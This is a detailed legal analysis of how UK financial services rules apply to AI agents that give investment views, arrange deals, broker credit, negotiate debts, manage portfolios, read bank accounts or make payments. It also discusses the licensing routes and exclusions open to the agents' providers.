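A newspaper columnist who recommends a share is advising readers on its merits, but article 54 of *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001* usually excludes the column from regulated advice. The exclusion covers written advice in a newspaper, magazine or other periodical, or in "a service comprising regularly updated news or information". It applies only if the principal purpose of the publication or service, including its advertising, is neither to give such advice nor to lead or enable people to buy the products concerned.

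A general-purpose agent could meet the purpose condition, since most of its use has nothing to do with investments. Its provider would struggle to show that it is a periodical or a news service, because an answer composed for one person at their request has little in common with a publication that all readers see. The provider of an agent with web search could argue that the words fit because the agent supplies updated information, but no UK court appears to have accepted the comparison with a publication. A voice agent faces a further difficulty, because the exclusion requires writing or another legible form, and the version for broadcasts covers only television and radio programmes.

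The exclusion also has a bar on personal recommendations. The bar refers to the paragraph of article 53 that deals with authorised firms, so an unauthorised provider might argue that it does not apply to them. Building a product on that argument would be unwise. An agent designed to help people invest fails the purpose condition anyway, and the exclusion does not cover arranging a deal after giving the advice.

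The FCA can certify that a publication or service meets the purpose conditions, and its certificate is conclusive evidence that it does. A provider with a real news product can therefore settle the question before launch.

### What personalised context changes

The FCA said in November that personalised context in language models complicates these questions, a problem that rarely arises with search engines or printed guides. An agent may remember earlier conversations, read linked bank accounts or hold a profile of the user, and any of this can influence its answer to a question that doesn't mention it.

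An agent asked "Is the Harbour Global fund any good?" might reply, if it has no other information, that the fund is cheap and well diversified. If its memory contains the user's plan to buy a house next year, it might instead reply that the fund is a poor choice for money they will need soon. The second answer takes account of the user's circumstances, even though the user did not include them in the question and may have forgotten ever mentioning them. For an authorised firm without permission to advise, that difference can determine whether the answer is lawful.

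Context can also supply elements of the test that an answer seems to lack:

- An earlier conversation can identify the investment. "Yes, put your bonus into it" is about a particular fund if the user asked about that fund last week.
- A linked account can turn a general remark into advice to sell. "You have too much in technology shares" is specific if the user owns shares in only one technology company.
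- Memory can replace the user's criteria with the agent's own. A list of funds is no longer simple filtering if the agent has silently removed those it thinks the user would dislike.

These effects are hard to see in the wording of an answer. A recommendation may read like a remark to the general public even though the agent's choice of fund depended on the user's age and salary. The law is unsettled on whether a model's processing of stored data is always a "consideration" of the user's circumstances. A firm can at least gather evidence by asking the agent the same question with and without the stored data. If the recommended product changes, the firm will find it hard to argue that the user's circumstances played no part.

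Personalisation matters less for an unauthorised provider than much of the discussion suggests. Turning off the agent's memory doesn't make "buy the Harbour Global fund" lawful, because the wider test doesn't depend on who the user is. For such a provider, personal context matters mainly when it identifies a product or turns facts into a steer. Stopping the agent from evaluating particular products at all is more reliable than turning off its memory.

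The autonomy scale in the Mills Review is also a poor guide to whether an agent is giving regulated advice. Mills thought the boundary between advice and guidance worked well while AI was a tool or collaborator, and became harder to apply once AI recommends and a person decides. That may describe where disputes will arise, but article 53 has no autonomy threshold, so even a chatbot that only answers questions can fall within it by recommending a share.

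### The dispute over general-purpose chatbots

The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose language models are not receiving regulated financial advice. It accepts that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably come within its remit, as EconoTimes reports. A homework assistant and an app called an investment adviser are easy to classify, but most personal agents are somewhere between the two.

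Fatchett, a solicitor, argues that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", though he accepts there are legal complications. He tested the position by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice.

The wording of article 53 gives the objection considerable support. If a user asks which fund to buy and a chatbot names one and gives reasons, it has given an opinion on the merits of buying a particular investment. Article 53 itself doesn't limit advice to products built to give it. Insurance Journal (2026), reporting on the Mills Review, naturally concluded that AI should offer no more than generic guidance, since only authorised businesses may give financial advice. If that is right, the FCA can't explain its position by saying that chatbots never give advice, because some of their answers clearly look like advice.

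Licensed firms already sell automated advice, and the FCA regulates it as advice even though no human forms a view on each customer. The argument that a model cannot advise because it has no opinions is therefore weak.

The better reply relies on the narrower business test that applies to investment advice. A company that sells a general writing and research tool can say that it is not in the business of giving investment advice, even if some users get such advice from the tool. This would explain why the FCA treats specialised tools differently, and it doesn't require the implausible claim that a recommendation to buy a fund isn't advice.

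The reply is strong for a general chatbot whose provider does not promote financial uses, but it weakens as the provider adds financial features. A company that advertises portfolio reviews, connects the agent to brokerage accounts or earns commission on funds is developing an investment business inside a general product, even if it calls the whole product general-purpose.

New legislation is unlikely to resolve this soon. In October, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The perimeter review that Mills proposed may not resolve it either. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open whether anything would change. For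 now, the FCA's position makes action against a purely general chatbot unlikely, but a court would not have to follow that position in a customer's claim.

### What a disclaimer can do

Many providers add a disclaimer to financial answers saying that they are not advice. Albu reports that the FCA has asked for disclaimers but also expects providers to back them with operational safeguards. For example, a control might stop the agent from naming a fund, or send users who ask about transferring a pension to a licensed adviser.

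Consumers appear to need the warning. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. A clear disclaimer could correct that belief, so it is worth having whatever its legal effect.

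A disclaimer has little effect on whether an answer is advice. Article 53 has no exception for advice that comes with a disclaimer. If an agent recommends buying a fund and gives reasons, the provider's product has still made a recommendation the user can act on, even if the answer ends with "this is not financial advice".

A disclaimer can affect only one of the two alternative tests for a personal recommendation, which is whether the firm presents an investment as suitable for the person. A prominent statement that the firm has not assessed suitability may help, provided the rest of the answer is consistent with it. The other test is whether the recommendation is based on the person's circumstances. If the agent used the customer's salary and debts to choose the fund, the recommendation is based on their circumstances even with a disclaimer.

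Disclaimers work best when they describe a real limit on the product. "This tool compares charges and does not recommend funds" is useful if the tool never recommends funds. If it sometimes does, the disclaimer becomes evidence that the provider knew where the regulatory boundary was and failed to keep the agent within it.

A business can be giving regulated investment advice even if it describes itself as something else. In *FCA v 24HR Trading Academy* (2021), an unauthorised company that called itself an academy sent clients "trading signals" through WhatsApp, telling them which trades to place and when. The High Court held that the company had advised on investments, arranged deals and communicated unlawful promotions.

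For an agent provider, the most important feature of the case is that the messages were short instructions about particular trades, not assessments of each client's needs. That was enough because the sender had no licence. An agent that sends its users an alert saying "buy Harbour Mining below £4.20" does something very similar. The case helps much less with a general chatbot that occasionally answers a question about shares. The company's business was trading, and it sent signals as a service, so the court did not have to decide when financial answers become a business within a much larger product.

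### Financial promotions

Under section 21 of FSMA, an unauthorised business must not communicate an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity unless an authorised firm has approved the communication. A separate Treasury order, the Financial Promotion Order 2005, defines the activities and products covered and contains dozens of exemptions.

An invitation asks the user to take a step, such as "open an account here". An inducement is less direct. The FCA takes the view in PERG that an inducement must aim to persuade or incite someone to invest, as judged by a reasonable observer, and that merely informing or educating people is not enough. "The Harbour Global fund charges 0.22%" is therefore unlikely to be a promotion by itself, but adding "thousands of our users have switched, and it takes two minutes" very probably makes it one.

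"Investment activity", like "investment" in the Regulated Activities Order, is a misleading phrase. It includes taking out many consumer loans and opening savings accounts, so a message can be a promotion even if recommending the same product is not investment advice. An exemption covers many promotions of ordinary deposits if they contain certain information. Since October 2023, the restriction has also covered promotions of most cryptoassets. An agent that recommends bitcoin may therefore put its provider in breach of section 21, even if the recommendation is not investment advice under article 53.

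A foreign provider's messages may be capable of having an effect in the UK even if the provider is not aiming at UK users. Communications directed only at people outside the UK can be exempt. A US provider that wants to rely on this exemption should keep UK users from accessing the relevant features in practice, because a disclaimer in its terms would be poor evidence that it had directed its communications elsewhere.

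#### Getting approval

An unauthorised provider can ask an authorised firm to approve its promotions, but the choice of firms is limited. Since February 2024, a firm has generally needed specific FCA permission to approve promotions for unauthorised businesses. The main exceptions cover promotions for the firm's own appointed representatives, for companies in its group, and for others promoting the firm's own products. A provider should check that any authorised firm willing to approve its promotions has permission to do so.

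A more serious obstacle is that the FCA's conduct rules for investments bar a firm from approving a promotion that will be made in the course of a personal visit, a telephone call or "other interactive dialogue". The FCA wrote this rule with salespeople in mind, before language models existed. A chat in which an agent responds to each message looks like interactive dialogue in the ordinary sense, although the provider can argue that a written exchange that leaves a record should be treated more like an email. If the rule applies, a firm cannot approve anything promotional that the agent composes during the chat.

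The safest design is to keep promotional text separate from the model's output. An authorised firm can approve a fixed panel that describes a fund, its charges and its risks, and the app can display it unchanged. The provider should instruct the agent not to add its own encouragement, and test whether it follows that instruction. If the agent adds "I'd go for this one" after the panel, the firm's approval does not cover that recommendation.

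#### Sponsored and commission-earning suggestions

Payment makes it more likely that a suggestion is a promotion. Suppose an agent helping with a household budget says that a loan from Harbour Finance would lower the user's monthly payments and adds a link, and the agent's provider earns £40 for each completed application. The provider is communicating in the course of business, and a reasonable observer would probably think the message was meant to persuade. The FCA's 2024 guidance on social media treats payment to influencers in much the same way.

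An agent can earn commission on a product it mentions without making a financial promotion. For example, a complete list of lenders in order of cost, with a link beside each, can still be information even if some of the links earn money. It is harder to argue that the list is only information if payment affects which lenders appear, how high they appear or how favourably the agent describes them. Telling the user about the commission is good practice, but it does not stop the agent's answer from being an inducement.

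The lender may be responsible as well, because "communicate" includes causing someone else to communicate. If the lender is authorised, the provider can display an advertisement that the lender has written and approved for that purpose, but the approval does not cover anything the agent adds. There is an exemption for businesses that merely transmit other people's material, but it requires that someone else devised the content and that the business does not select or change it. The provider cannot easily use this exemption if its agent decides which offer to mention and describes it in its own words.

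Two other exemptions might cover an agent's answers. A generic promotion, such as "index funds are a cheap way to invest", is exempt if it identifies neither the business that provides the investment nor anyone who deals in it. A link to a broker would remove the exemption. The second exemption is for one-off communications. A communication is more likely to qualify if it has a single recipient, the product was chosen with regard to that recipient's circumstances, and it isn't part of an organised marketing campaign. An agent's suggestion in a private conversation may satisfy the first two factors, but a programme of paid placement would look a lot like a marketing campaign.

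Relying on the one-off exemption is risky for an unauthorised provider of investment suggestions. The provider would have to show that the agent chose the fund for this particular user, which closely matches the definition of a personal recommendation. That evidence might help the provider defend itself against an allegation under section 21, but it would also help to prove that the provider was advising on investments without authorisation.

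## When an agent arranges, borrows or invests for its user

A provider can need FCA authorisation because its agent helps a user complete a transaction, even if the agent never offers an opinion. Suppose a user has already decided to buy the Harbour Global fund and tells the agent to place the order. The provider may be arranging the deal. If the user also lets the agent choose the fund, the provider may be managing the user's investments. Loans, existing debts and insurance have their own tests, and an exclusion that applies to one product often does not apply to another.

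### Arranging deals in investments

Article 25(1) of *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001* covers making arrangements for another person to buy or sell a particular investment. An agent that submits one user's order for the Harbour Global fund is within it. Article 25(2) covers making arrangements "with a view to" a person who takes part in them buying or selling investments. A provider that connects its app to three brokers so that users can trade whenever they like may be within this provision before anyone has placed an order.

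The article applies to securities, structured deposits and relevant investments, so it covers shares, funds, personal pensions and insurance, but not ordinary deposits. An agent can therefore find and open a plain savings account without its provider arranging a deal in investments, although moving money into it may be a payment service.

Article 25(2) could cover almost any financial website, since almost all of them help someone to invest. The FCA's *PERG 8.32 Arranging deals in investments* limits it according to the purpose of the arrangements. A publisher that carries a broker's advertisement normally falls outside the article because its purpose is to publish advertisements, even if some readers go on to buy shares. The same reasoning protects a general-purpose agent that happens to display a broker's link. The provider of a feature called "Invest" would find it much harder to rely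 on this reasoning, because the feature is clearly meant to help users invest.

Exclusions also limit article 25, and several apply to only one limb. *Making arrangements with a view*, a barristers' commentary on the High Court's decision in *FCA v Avacade* (2020), notes that the court treated the limbs and the exceptions as "interlocking" provisions. A provider that falls outside article 25(1) still has to check article 25(2).

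### Arrangements that do not bring about the deal

Article 26 excludes arrangements from article 25(1) if they do not, or would not, bring about the transaction. In the FCA's view, a person brings about a transaction only if it would not take place without that person's involvement.

An agent clearly falls within the exclusion if it reminds a user about the end of the tax year, explains how to open a brokerage account, or lists the charges of several funds and leaves the user to place an order elsewhere. An agent that logs in to the user's brokerage account and submits the order falls outside the exclusion, even if the user could have done the same thing in two minutes, because the FCA's test concerns the chain of events that led to this purchase, and the agent's step was an essential part of it.

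A form that the agent fills in and the user sends is harder to classify. If the user has chosen the investment and only wants to avoid typing an address, the agent's help probably matters too little to bring about the deal. That changes if the agent also found the product and handled the identity checks. In *Adams v Options UK Personal Pensions* (2021), the Court of Appeal held that an unlicensed introducer had arranged a deal after it encouraged a man to move his pension and helped with the paperwork. The introducer's part counted even though a licensed pension company made its own decision to accept the application. The case involved much more persuasion than a form-filling tool would normally supply, so it is more relevant to agents that combine several functions than to those that only fill in forms.

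### Passing messages between the parties

Article 27 excludes merely providing a means of communication, but only from article 25(2). The FCA regards "merely" as the crucial word.

A plain link to a broker's site fits, as does a window in which the user types messages to the broker and the agent passes them on unchanged. A provider that has agreed to carry a broker's promotion is likely to lose the exclusion if it does any of the following:

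- puts its own brand on the broker's service, alone or jointly
- endorses the service or encourages users to respond
- negotiates special rates for its users
- presents the service as something it has arranged for their benefit

A general agent that can operate any website often has no agreement with the broker, so the list may not apply to it. The FCA's guidance on order routing, where a business passes a customer's order to someone else, is more of a problem. Under it, a business is no longer merely helping people to communicate if it adds value, for example with formatted screens, audit trails or a check that the order is complete. An agent that turns "put £500 in that fund" into a valid order does at least as much. Features that make agent trading safer, such as a log of every instruction, can therefore weaken the provider's claim to this exclusion. A provider should still keep the log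 and look for a different legal route.

Earning commission on the resulting business suggests that a provider made its arrangements with a view to deals. However, the FCA accepts that a business can earn commission and still rely on article 27 if it merely allows the communication to take place. Contacting customers first also counts against a provider. In the same guidance, the FCA says that a call centre that answers enquiries and sends out literature on request may be outside article 25(2), while one that calls potential customers on a broker's behalf is likely to be inside it. An agent that messages users about a partner's fund looks more like the second call centre.

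### Introductions, and help that only the user pays for

Article 33 allows a provider to be paid for sending users to a licensed firm in one fairly narrow case, as the FCA's *PERG 8.33 Introducing* explains. The introduction must be to an authorised or exempt person, or to someone else carrying on such business lawfully, and its aim must be independent advice or independent management.

A provider can therefore earn a fee when its agent passes a user to an independent financial adviser. The exclusion does not cover introductions to a fund company, whose advice would not be independent. It also does not cover introductions to a share-dealing app that only carries out orders, which is probably the partnership most agent providers have in mind. Article 33 applies only to article 25(2), so if the agent then submits the user's application for a particular investment, the provider has to consider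 article 25(1) separately.

Article 29 is less well known and may suit some agents better. It covers arrangements for a deal that the user makes with or through an authorised firm, if the user either gets advice on the deal from an authorised firm or is clearly not seeking advice from the agent's provider. The provider must not keep any reward from anyone except the user. An agent funded by subscriptions could meet these conditions when a user says "buy 20 shares in Harbour Mining through my broker". The exclusion can cover the order itself as well as the introduction. It would not apply if the broker paid the provider commission, unless the provider accounted to the user for the money.

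A user who asks "which of these should I buy?" also falls outside article 29, unless the provider's agent declines to answer and recommends getting advice from an authorised firm. If the agent regularly answers such questions, the provider will have trouble showing that its users want only their orders placed.

The exclusion is also unavailable to a provider that does the arranging as an "investment firm", a category inherited from EU law that broadly covers businesses whose regular professional work includes passing on clients' orders for securities. A company that sells an agent for trading shares is likely to be an investment firm. The provider of a general assistant that occasionally places an order has a better argument that it is not one, but no UK court appears to have ruled on that argument.

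### Borrowing

Under article 36A, a business carries on the regulated activity of credit broking just by introducing an individual who wants credit to a lender or another credit broker. In the car loan example, the app company cannot avoid article 36A by having the agent send the user to a licensed comparison site, because the site is a credit broker. Introductions to leasing companies can count too, so an agent that finds the user a car lease may raise the same issue.

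The article also covers presenting or offering a credit agreement, and helping an individual by doing preparatory work for one. According to Gough Square Chambers' *Consumer credit column* (2022), preparatory work appears to include any work that could lead to a regulated agreement. On that reading, an agent that gathers payslips for a loan application is credit broking. A court might require a closer connection to an actual agreement, but completing the lender's application form is preparatory work on any sensible reading.

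The exclusion in article 36C for people who receive no fee applies to preparatory work but not to introductions (*PART II SPECIFIED ACTIVITIES*). If an agent is free and earns no commission, its provider can rely on the exclusion when the agent fills in the form of a lender the user has already chosen, but not when the agent finds a lender and introduces the user. "Fee" includes any form of financial consideration, so commission from the lender rules out the exclusion, and a subscription that pays for the form-filling feature very probably does too.

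Credit broking has no exclusion for merely enabling people to communicate, so a provider of links to lenders has to argue that it has not made an introduction at all. That argument is reasonable if the agent names a lender in answer to a factual question, but weak if the agent transfers the user's details, or chooses a lender and opens the lender's application page.

A few borrowers and products fall outside these rules:

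- Gough Square Chambers point out that credit broking concerns only individuals and "relevant recipients of credit", a term that includes small partnerships. An agent that finds a loan for a limited company is outside article 36A, but one that finds a loan for a sole trader may be inside it.
- Mortgages generally come under article 25A, which has two limbs like those of article 25. A provider can be paid for introducing a borrower to a licensed mortgage firm if it tells the borrower about the payment beforehand and meets the other conditions of article 33A. That exclusion covers the introduction but not an agent that completes the mortgage application.

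### Buy now, pay later at an agent's checkout

Many online shops let customers split a payment into interest-free instalments. These agreements used to be exempt if the customer repaid within 12 months in no more than 12 instalments. Since 15 July 2026 they have been regulated when a separate lender provides the credit, while credit from the shop itself can still be exempt.

Without a new exclusion, article 36FB, shops offering the instalments would have become credit brokers. The Treasury intended the exclusion to let most shops go on offering them without a credit broking licence. An agent provider is usually neither the shop nor the lender, but *BNPL Draft SI*, an earlier Treasury draft, refers to "intermediaries" that benefit from article 36FB, a term that sounds wide enough to include an agent. A provider should check its role against the final wording of the article before relying on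 the draft.

The exclusion is also limited to this type of credit. The ordinary rules on credit broking apply if the agent selects a two-year loan with interest at the checkout, or applies for a store card to get 10% off.

An agent told to "buy the washing machine as cheaply as possible" might choose instalments because they cost nothing extra. The user would then have borrowed money without deciding to. The simplest safeguard is to make the agent pay in full unless the user has asked for credit, and to have it hand any credit application back to the user. Handing back the application also makes it easier to argue that the provider made no introduction, since the user dealt with the lender directly.

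### Debts the user already has

Helping with existing debts can involve debt counselling (article 39E) and debt adjusting (article 39D). The FCA's *credit-related regulated activity* lists the two separately, so permission for one does not include the other. Debt adjusting includes negotiating with a lender on the borrower's behalf about how the borrower will discharge the debt, as an agent does when it asks a credit card company to accept £50 a month and freeze the interest.

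Both activities concern debts under credit or hire agreements, so an agent is not debt adjusting when it negotiates next year's broadband price or agrees a payment plan for council tax. A mobile phone bill can include a charge for calls and a loan for the handset. Negotiating arrears on the loan may need permission, even though negotiating the rest of the bill does not.

If an agent sends a proposal the user has written, without changing it, there is a fair argument that the user is doing the negotiating. That argument fails once the agent decides how much to offer or replies to the lender's counter-offer. Making the service free doesn't remove the need for permission, because neither activity has an exclusion like article 36C, and debt charities need permission too.

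Helping a user replace three card debts with one cheaper loan can involve several regulated activities. Telling the user to do it is likely to be debt counselling, finding the lender is credit broking, and settling the old debts on negotiated terms is debt adjusting. A licensed credit broker that adds this feature to its agent may need a wider permission.

### Comparing, buying and renewing insurance

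Article 25 covers the same broad range of insurance as the article on advice. The FCA's definitions of the article's two limbs, *arranging (bringing about) deals in investments* and *making arrangements with a view to transactions in investments*, both include general insurance and pure protection policies. A paid subscription that includes an insurance feature may be enough to meet the remuneration test, even without commission on each policy.

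The exclusions are narrower for insurance than for other investments. Article 29 does not apply to insurance, and article 33 applies only if the arrangements also meet the requirements of article 33B. Article 33B covers a business that provides information about policies or potential customers but takes no further step to help conclude a contract.

An agent that lists five travel policies with their prices can fall within article 33B if it does nothing more. If it also enters the user's age and medical history to get a quotation, or passes the user's answers to the insurer's checkout, it is helping to conclude a contract. Price comparison sites hold FCA permission for this reason, and the provider of an agent that does the same job will probably need it too.

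Renewing car or home insurance is generally a new purchase, even though the user already has a policy, because most of these policies last a year. An agent that warns the user about a price rise is providing information, but if it cancels the old policy and takes out a cheaper one, it has arranged a deal and may also have accepted the new contract on the user's behalf. Help with a claim comes under a separate article, 39A, which covers assisting in the administration and performance of an insurance contract. An agent can tell the user where to find the claim form without authorisation, but it may need authorisation to negotiate the payout.

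A shop that sells a breakdown policy with a washing machine may be able to use article 72B, an exclusion for sellers of certain goods and services. The provider of an agent that buys the machine for a user is not the seller, so it cannot assume the shop's exclusion also covers the provider.

### Dealing as the user's agent

Article 21 covers buying and selling investments as agent. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of a person who can commit someone else to a contract, so the dealer would be the provider, not its software.

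Whether the provider is dealing or arranging depends on who makes the contract. If the agent sends an instruction to a broker and the broker buys the shares, the broker is dealing and the agent's provider is probably arranging. If the provider accepts a seller's offer on the user's behalf, the provider is dealing. Most share-dealing features will work the first way because they run through a broker's account. Insurance purchases more often work the second way because the agent may accept the insurer's terms directly.

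Article 22 contains an exclusion much like the one in article 29. It covers deals with or through authorised firms where the user is not looking to the provider for advice and the provider keeps no reward from anyone other than the user. It does not cover insurance, and investment firms cannot use it. A provider will usually reach the same result under both articles.

### Managing investments

An agent has most control when the user sets a goal and lets it choose the trades. Article 37 covers managing another person's assets "in circumstances involving the exercise of discretion", if the assets include, or may include, securities or certain other investments. Access to the user's brokerage account is enough, and the provider need not hold the assets.

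Albu reports that investment decisions made "at speed and scale" are among the FCA's main concerns. Yet the FCA's list of five activities does not include managing investments. The list only gives examples, so the omission does not mean that managing investments needs no authorisation, but a provider that used the list as a checklist could miss the activity that best describes its product.

Whether the provider exercises discretion depends on what the user has left undecided.

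| What the user tells the agent | What remains for the agent to decide | Most likely activity |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy £100 of the Harbour Global fund on the first of each month." | Nothing of substance | Arranging |
| "Keep 60% in this fund and 40% in that one, and correct it every quarter." | Nothing beyond arithmetic | Arranging |
| "Suggest trades, and wait for me to approve each one." | What to suggest | Advising and arranging |
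| "Suggest trades, and go ahead if I haven't replied in an hour." | Whether to trade when the user is silent | Managing |
| "Grow this into a house deposit in five years, and don't take big risks." | What to buy and sell, and when | Managing |

Existing practice suggests that software can exercise discretion even though it follows its programming. Online investment services already run customers' portfolios by algorithm under FCA permission to manage investments. The FCA also treats copy trading, in which a customer's account automatically repeats another trader's deals, as a form of investment management if the customer takes no action on each trade. A language model that reads the news and decides to sell has more room for judgement than either of these systems.

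An agent that chooses investments within limits set in advance still has discretion. Human portfolio managers also work within limits, such as a ban on tobacco shares or a maximum holding in one company, and they are still managing investments. A spending cap reduces the harm an agent can do, but the agent still chooses the trades. Business Quarter reports that the FCA's consumer guidance gives two methods of control, approving each transaction and setting limits beforehand. When the transactions are investments, the two methods can lead to different regulated activities.

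If the user approves each trade, the provider is no longer managing investments, because the final decision is the user's. This rarely removes the need for permission, because recommending particular investments and arranging deals are also regulated activities. An agent that proposes selling one fund and buying another is making such a recommendation, and when it places the approved order, its provider is arranging a deal.

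The approval also has to reflect a real decision by the user. A user makes one if they see the investment, the amount and the reason, and can refuse without stopping the service from working. This is less clear if the user taps "approve all" on 40 trades a day, or gave a general approval at sign-up. No court appears to have decided how carefully a user must consider an approval, so a provider that relies on approvals would benefit from recording what each user saw and how often users refused.

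Article 38 contains an exclusion for people who manage assets under a power of attorney, but it applies only if an authorised or exempt person, or an overseas person acting lawfully, takes all the routine decisions about the investments. An unlicensed provider whose own software takes those decisions cannot use the exclusion, even if its terms ask the user to grant formal authority.

Article 64 also makes it a regulated activity to agree to carry on most of these activities. A provider that signs users up for automatic investing in March and switches the feature on in May may already need permission in March.

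### Cryptoassets

From 25 October 2027, arranging deals in cryptoassets and dealing in them will be separate regulated activities. The FCA's *Cryptoasset regulated activities* lists both kinds of arranging, dealing as principal and as agent, and several activities more relevant to exchanges and custodians, but not advising on cryptoassets or managing them. An agent that chooses when to buy bitcoin may therefore be outside article 37, but its provider is still likely to need permission if the agent also places the orders. Shares and bonds recorded on a blockchain can already be securities, and the existing articles apply to those that are.

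The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001* includes new exclusions for cryptoasset arrangements that do not cause a deal, for introductions and for enabling parties to communicate. Their titles are almost the same as those of articles 26, 33 and 27. Despite the similar titles, Linklaters' *UK FCA drafts cryptoasset perimeter guidance* explains that the FCA warned firms not to assume the exclusions will work as they do in traditional finance, and that there is no cryptoasset exclusion for dealing as agent within a corporate group.

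Until then, a provider whose agent places orders to buy or sell cryptoassets for users may still need to register under the money laundering regulations. These define an exchange provider widely enough to include a business that arranges exchanges between cryptoassets and money. That registration will not automatically become authorisation.

The FCA's *PS26/18* (2026), published on 16 September, contains the final guidance on the new activities. Firms that want to use the transitional arrangements must apply between 30 September 2026 and 28 February 2027. The FCA expects to publish further guidance in early 2027, after the Treasury amends the underlying regulations, so a provider may have to apply before that guidance is final.

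## When an agent reads bank accounts or makes payments

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 contain their own version of the general prohibition. Regulation 138 makes it a criminal offence to provide a payment service in the UK, or purport to do so, without the right status. Businesses with that status include banks, authorised payment institutions and registered account information businesses. A credit broker's or investment adviser's FSMA permission does not confer it. The Electronic Money Regulations 2011 contain a similar ban on issuing electronic money, which is broadly a prepaid balance that the customer can spend with other businesses.

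An activity counts as a payment service only if a business carries it out as a regular occupation or business activity. The FCA would not generally expect a solicitor to need a payments licence merely for running a client account (PERG, chapter 15). An agent provider could make a similar argument if its agent occasionally paid for something as part of a larger job. The argument is weak for an app that promises to do the user's shopping, because paying is a large part of what the user signed up for.

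Both sets of regulations are still in force in December 2026. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) proposes updating them, and nearly 1,200 firms are authorised or registered under them. The consultation closed on 6 October, and Buckingham Capital Consulting's *UK payment services regulation 2026* (2026) reports that nothing had yet changed for firms. Smaller amendments have taken effect, including a rule that since 28 April 2026 has generally required payment firms to give customers 90 days' notice and an explanation before closing an account.

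### Reading balances through open banking

Suppose a user asks whether they can afford a £600 holiday, and the agent checks two current accounts and a credit card at three banks. The agent can do this through open banking, which lets outside businesses connect to bank accounts with the customer's consent. The agent's provider is probably offering an account information service, an online service that gives the user consolidated information about payment accounts held elsewhere. Processed information counts too, so the provider can't avoid the definition by having the agent reply "you'll have £40 left until payday" instead of showing the balances.

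Current accounts, credit card accounts and easy-access savings accounts are generally payment accounts. Pensions and share portfolios are not, so this part of the law does not cover an agent that reads only those.

Many app companies buy their bank connections from a licensed data business, but they may still need their own registration. Under PERG, when several businesses handle the data, the one that needs authorisation or registration is the one that provides the consolidated information to the user, at the user's request. If the user asks the agent and the agent answers, that business is likely to be the agent provider, even though another company fetched the data.

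The agent provider has a better case for not needing its own authorisation if the licensed firm deals with the user directly, shows them the account information, and sends a copy to the agent provider on the user's instructions. The agent provider might then use the data only to check whether the user can afford a purchase. The case is weaker if the agent reports balances and spending in its own replies. Alternatively, the agent provider could act as the licensed firm's registered agent, in the legal sense, with the firm taking responsibility for the service.

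A registered provider may look only at the accounts the user has chosen, and may use the data only for the service the user has explicitly requested. An agent that reads a current account to plan a budget cannot use that data to choose which loan advertisements to show, unless the user has also asked for that service. The provider must also ask the user to reconfirm their consent every 90 days.

### Starting a transfer from the user's bank

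If a user tells an agent to pay a plumber £180 from their current account, and the agent sends the order to the bank, the agent's provider is probably offering a payment initiation service. The regulations define this as an online service that initiates a payment order at the user's request from an account held with another provider. A business can offer this service without handling the money, and the regulations forbid it to hold the payer's money in connection with the service.

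Payment initiation requires authorisation, because neither the lighter registration for account information businesses nor small payment institution status covers it. A bank that puts an agent in its own app needs no further authorisation for the agent to move money between accounts at that bank, because the bank is carrying out its own customer's order and already has the status to do so.

Buckingham Capital Consulting compares two AI purchasing platforms. One recommends a purchase and sends the user to their bank or payment provider to approve and complete it, so it may only be supplying technology or information. The other has the customer's authority to start payments whenever certain conditions are met, which looks much more like a payment initiation service.

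An agent provider may not need authorisation if a licensed intermediary is really the business providing the service. Evidence of this would include a contract between the intermediary and the user, a consent screen that names the intermediary, and the intermediary's control over whether the order goes to the bank. Using an intermediary helps much less if the user deals only with the agent provider, which decides when to pay and uses the licensed firm without the user seeing it.

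An agent that operates a web browser could avoid the intermediary by logging in to the user's bank and filling in the transfer form. Although this design is the easiest to build, it is probably the hardest to justify, because the definition of payment initiation does not depend on which technical connection a business uses. The user may also have to give the agent a password, which can breach the user's duty to take all reasonable steps to keep security credentials safe.

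A payment initiation business also must not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of a transaction that the payer has notified to it. This rule is awkward for agents that choose the payee or the amount themselves. "Pay the plumber £180" specifies both, while "Buy the cheapest printer that fits my cartridges" leaves both to the agent. A provider could argue that the user notified it of a range, but nothing in the regulations clearly adapts the rule to a payee the agent chooses later.

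### Paying with a stored card or network token

An agent that pays by card at an ordinary online checkout may not need a payments licence. The shop's payment company processes the payment, and the user's card issuer decides whether to approve it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says a system that only stores card details or passes them to merchants may not need authorisation, although data protection requirements may still apply.

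This broadly fits the FCA's view in PERG that a business is not initiating payments if it passes on card details and an order without coming into possession of the payer's personalised security credentials. If an agent also collects the one-time passcode from the user's messages, its provider can no longer rely on that view and has to consider again whether it is initiating payments.

A network token is a substitute card number that a card network issues for use in a particular place, such as one phone or one shop. It can limit where an agent can spend and save the provider from storing the real card number. Using a token does not determine who needs authorisation. If the agent provider only requests a token from a licensed issuer, the arrangement is close to the stored-card design. If the provider contracts with users to give them a card or another means of paying, and processes their payments,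 it may be issuing a payment instrument, which needs authorisation.

Whether an agent provider needs authorisation also depends on who receives the money. A provider that charges the user's card £180 and then pays the retailer £180 has handled the money itself, so it cannot rely on the argument that it only passed on card details. If the agent chooses instalments at the checkout, the credit broking rules may also apply.

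### Holding money or controlling a wallet

Some providers want users to load money into an account for the agent to spend. If the user adds £200 to a balance that the agent can spend at many shops, that balance is probably electronic money, and the business that issues it needs authorisation or registration under the 2011 regulations. If the provider takes £180 for one purchase and passes it straight to the retailer, without opening an account for the user, it may be carrying on money remittance, the legal category for simple money transmission.

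An agent provider can often avoid issuing electronic money by having a licensed firm issue the balance, contract with the user and protect the money. Pooling users' money in an ordinary business bank account does not have the same effect, because the provider still holds the money for them, even if the bank is well regulated.

Using a licensed firm's wallet deals with custody of the money, but the agent provider may still need its own authorisation for the payment instructions. The licensed firm issues the electronic money and holds the balance. If the agent has power to spend that balance, the agent provider may be initiating payments from an account held with another provider.

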